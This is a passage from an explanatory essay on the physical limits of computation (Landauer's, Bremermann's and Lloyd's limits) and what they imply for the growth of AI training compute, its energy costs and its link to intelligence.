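Money is a less immediate limit than power supply. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips become much cheaper, electricity will be most of the cost, and the efficiency limit will then set a minimum price for computing.

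### Is there room for machines far beyond the brain?

Several writers on the long-term future have taken the distant limits as evidence that computers could become vastly more powerful. Ray Kurzweil used Lloyd's calculations in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to argue that machines could go far beyond biological brains. Nick Bostrom estimated in 2003 that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10^42 operations per second, and that reproducing all human thought in history would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations in total. In a 1999 study, Anders Sandberg examined how heat, gravity and signal delays would shape "Jupiter brains", computers the size of planets.

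Landauer's limit supports the claim that physics leaves room for more computation, without relying on Bremermann's limit. At Landauer's limit, one gigawatt could power 7 × 10^25 16-bit operations per second, equal to 70 billion brains at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 operations per second per brain. New Carlisle already has the computing power of 700,000 brains by the same estimate, or 7,000 if a brain needs 10^17 operations per second.

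Room for improvement does not, however, mean that the improvement will happen. Markov calls some limits "hopelessly loose" and thinks engineers can ignore them. He notes that Moore's law could continue for 150 years under Lloyd's analysis and 600 under Krauss and Starkman's, whereas the semiconductor industry's roadmap in 2014 projected 10 to 20. He also warns against treating practical obstacles as permanent, because engineers have got round many of them. He advises examining the assumptions behind a limit once it starts to obstruct progress.

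### Ten years and a century

Epoch AI estimates that training computation has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. Ten more years at this rate would multiply the largest run by about 10 million, to 5 × 10^33 operations. If chips continue to improve at the usual pace, they would by then be about 13 times as efficient as Rubin. At 16 bits, the run would use 65,000 terawatt-hours, about twice the electricity the world generates in a year. At 4 bits, it would use a quarter of the world's annual generation. Both figures assume that the chips always run at full speed.

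Even at Ho and colleagues' limit, the 16-bit version would use 4,600 terawatt-hours, roughly what the United States generates in a year, and cost about 460 billion dollars at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The present growth rate is therefore very unlikely to last ten years, even though Bremermann's limit would still be almost as far away as it is now. Over this period, the stronger case is that practical limits will slow the growth of computation. If growth slowed to doubling every year, the largest run would still be about 1,000 times larger in ten years.

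Even distant limits matter over several decades because exponential growth closes huge gaps quickly. If training compute grows fivefold per year, a training run 21 years from now would need as much energy as all the sunlight that falls on Earth in a year, even at Landauer's limit. Erasing only 16 bits per operation instead of 4,800 would delay this by less than four years. A training run would reach Bremermann's 10^93 bits after 90 years. Growth at this rate therefore has to end within decades, but these dates can't be used to predict how powerful computers will be when it does.

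Levitin's forecast of 75 to 80 years to the quantum limit has the same weakness. At one doubling every 2.7 years, the 53 doublings it requires would take about 140 years. Ordinary chips would reach Ho and colleagues' limit after roughly 20 years and Landauer's after about 40, and further progress would require reversible computing. Aaronson doubted that Moore's law would last anywhere near that long, but still valued the quantum limit for its implications for physics. He said that a theory allowing infinitely fast computation might have something wrong with it, in the article that Physics Today reprinted from the Inside Science News Service.

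### More computation and more intelligence

These comparisons measure computation, and a faster computer is not necessarily more intelligent. Carlsmith stresses that a machine with the brain's computing power also needs enough memory and the right software, which may be very hard to create. By his central estimate, a brain performs 10^24 operations in its first 30 years. Training Grok 4 took 500 times as many, yet a 30-year-old can still do many things the model cannot.

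In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that ten times as much computation lowered a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, by about 11 percent. At that rate, halving the loss takes a million times as much computation. Still, small reductions in loss have often come with large gains in what models can do.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in 2017 that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, and that improving the brain alone therefore soon brings little. If he is right, AI could stop improving long before it reaches any physical limit. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023), a paper about the search for life, raises the possibility that physical constraints such as noise could keep computation from reaching some levels of intelligence. Noise is a weak reason to expect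 this of digital machines, because von Neumann's redundancy lets them run long calculations reliably if errors are rare and independent.

Better software can also make up for slow progress in hardware. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. The energy efficiency of chips improves by only about 30 percent per year, so most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, including smaller models that perform as well as larger ones.
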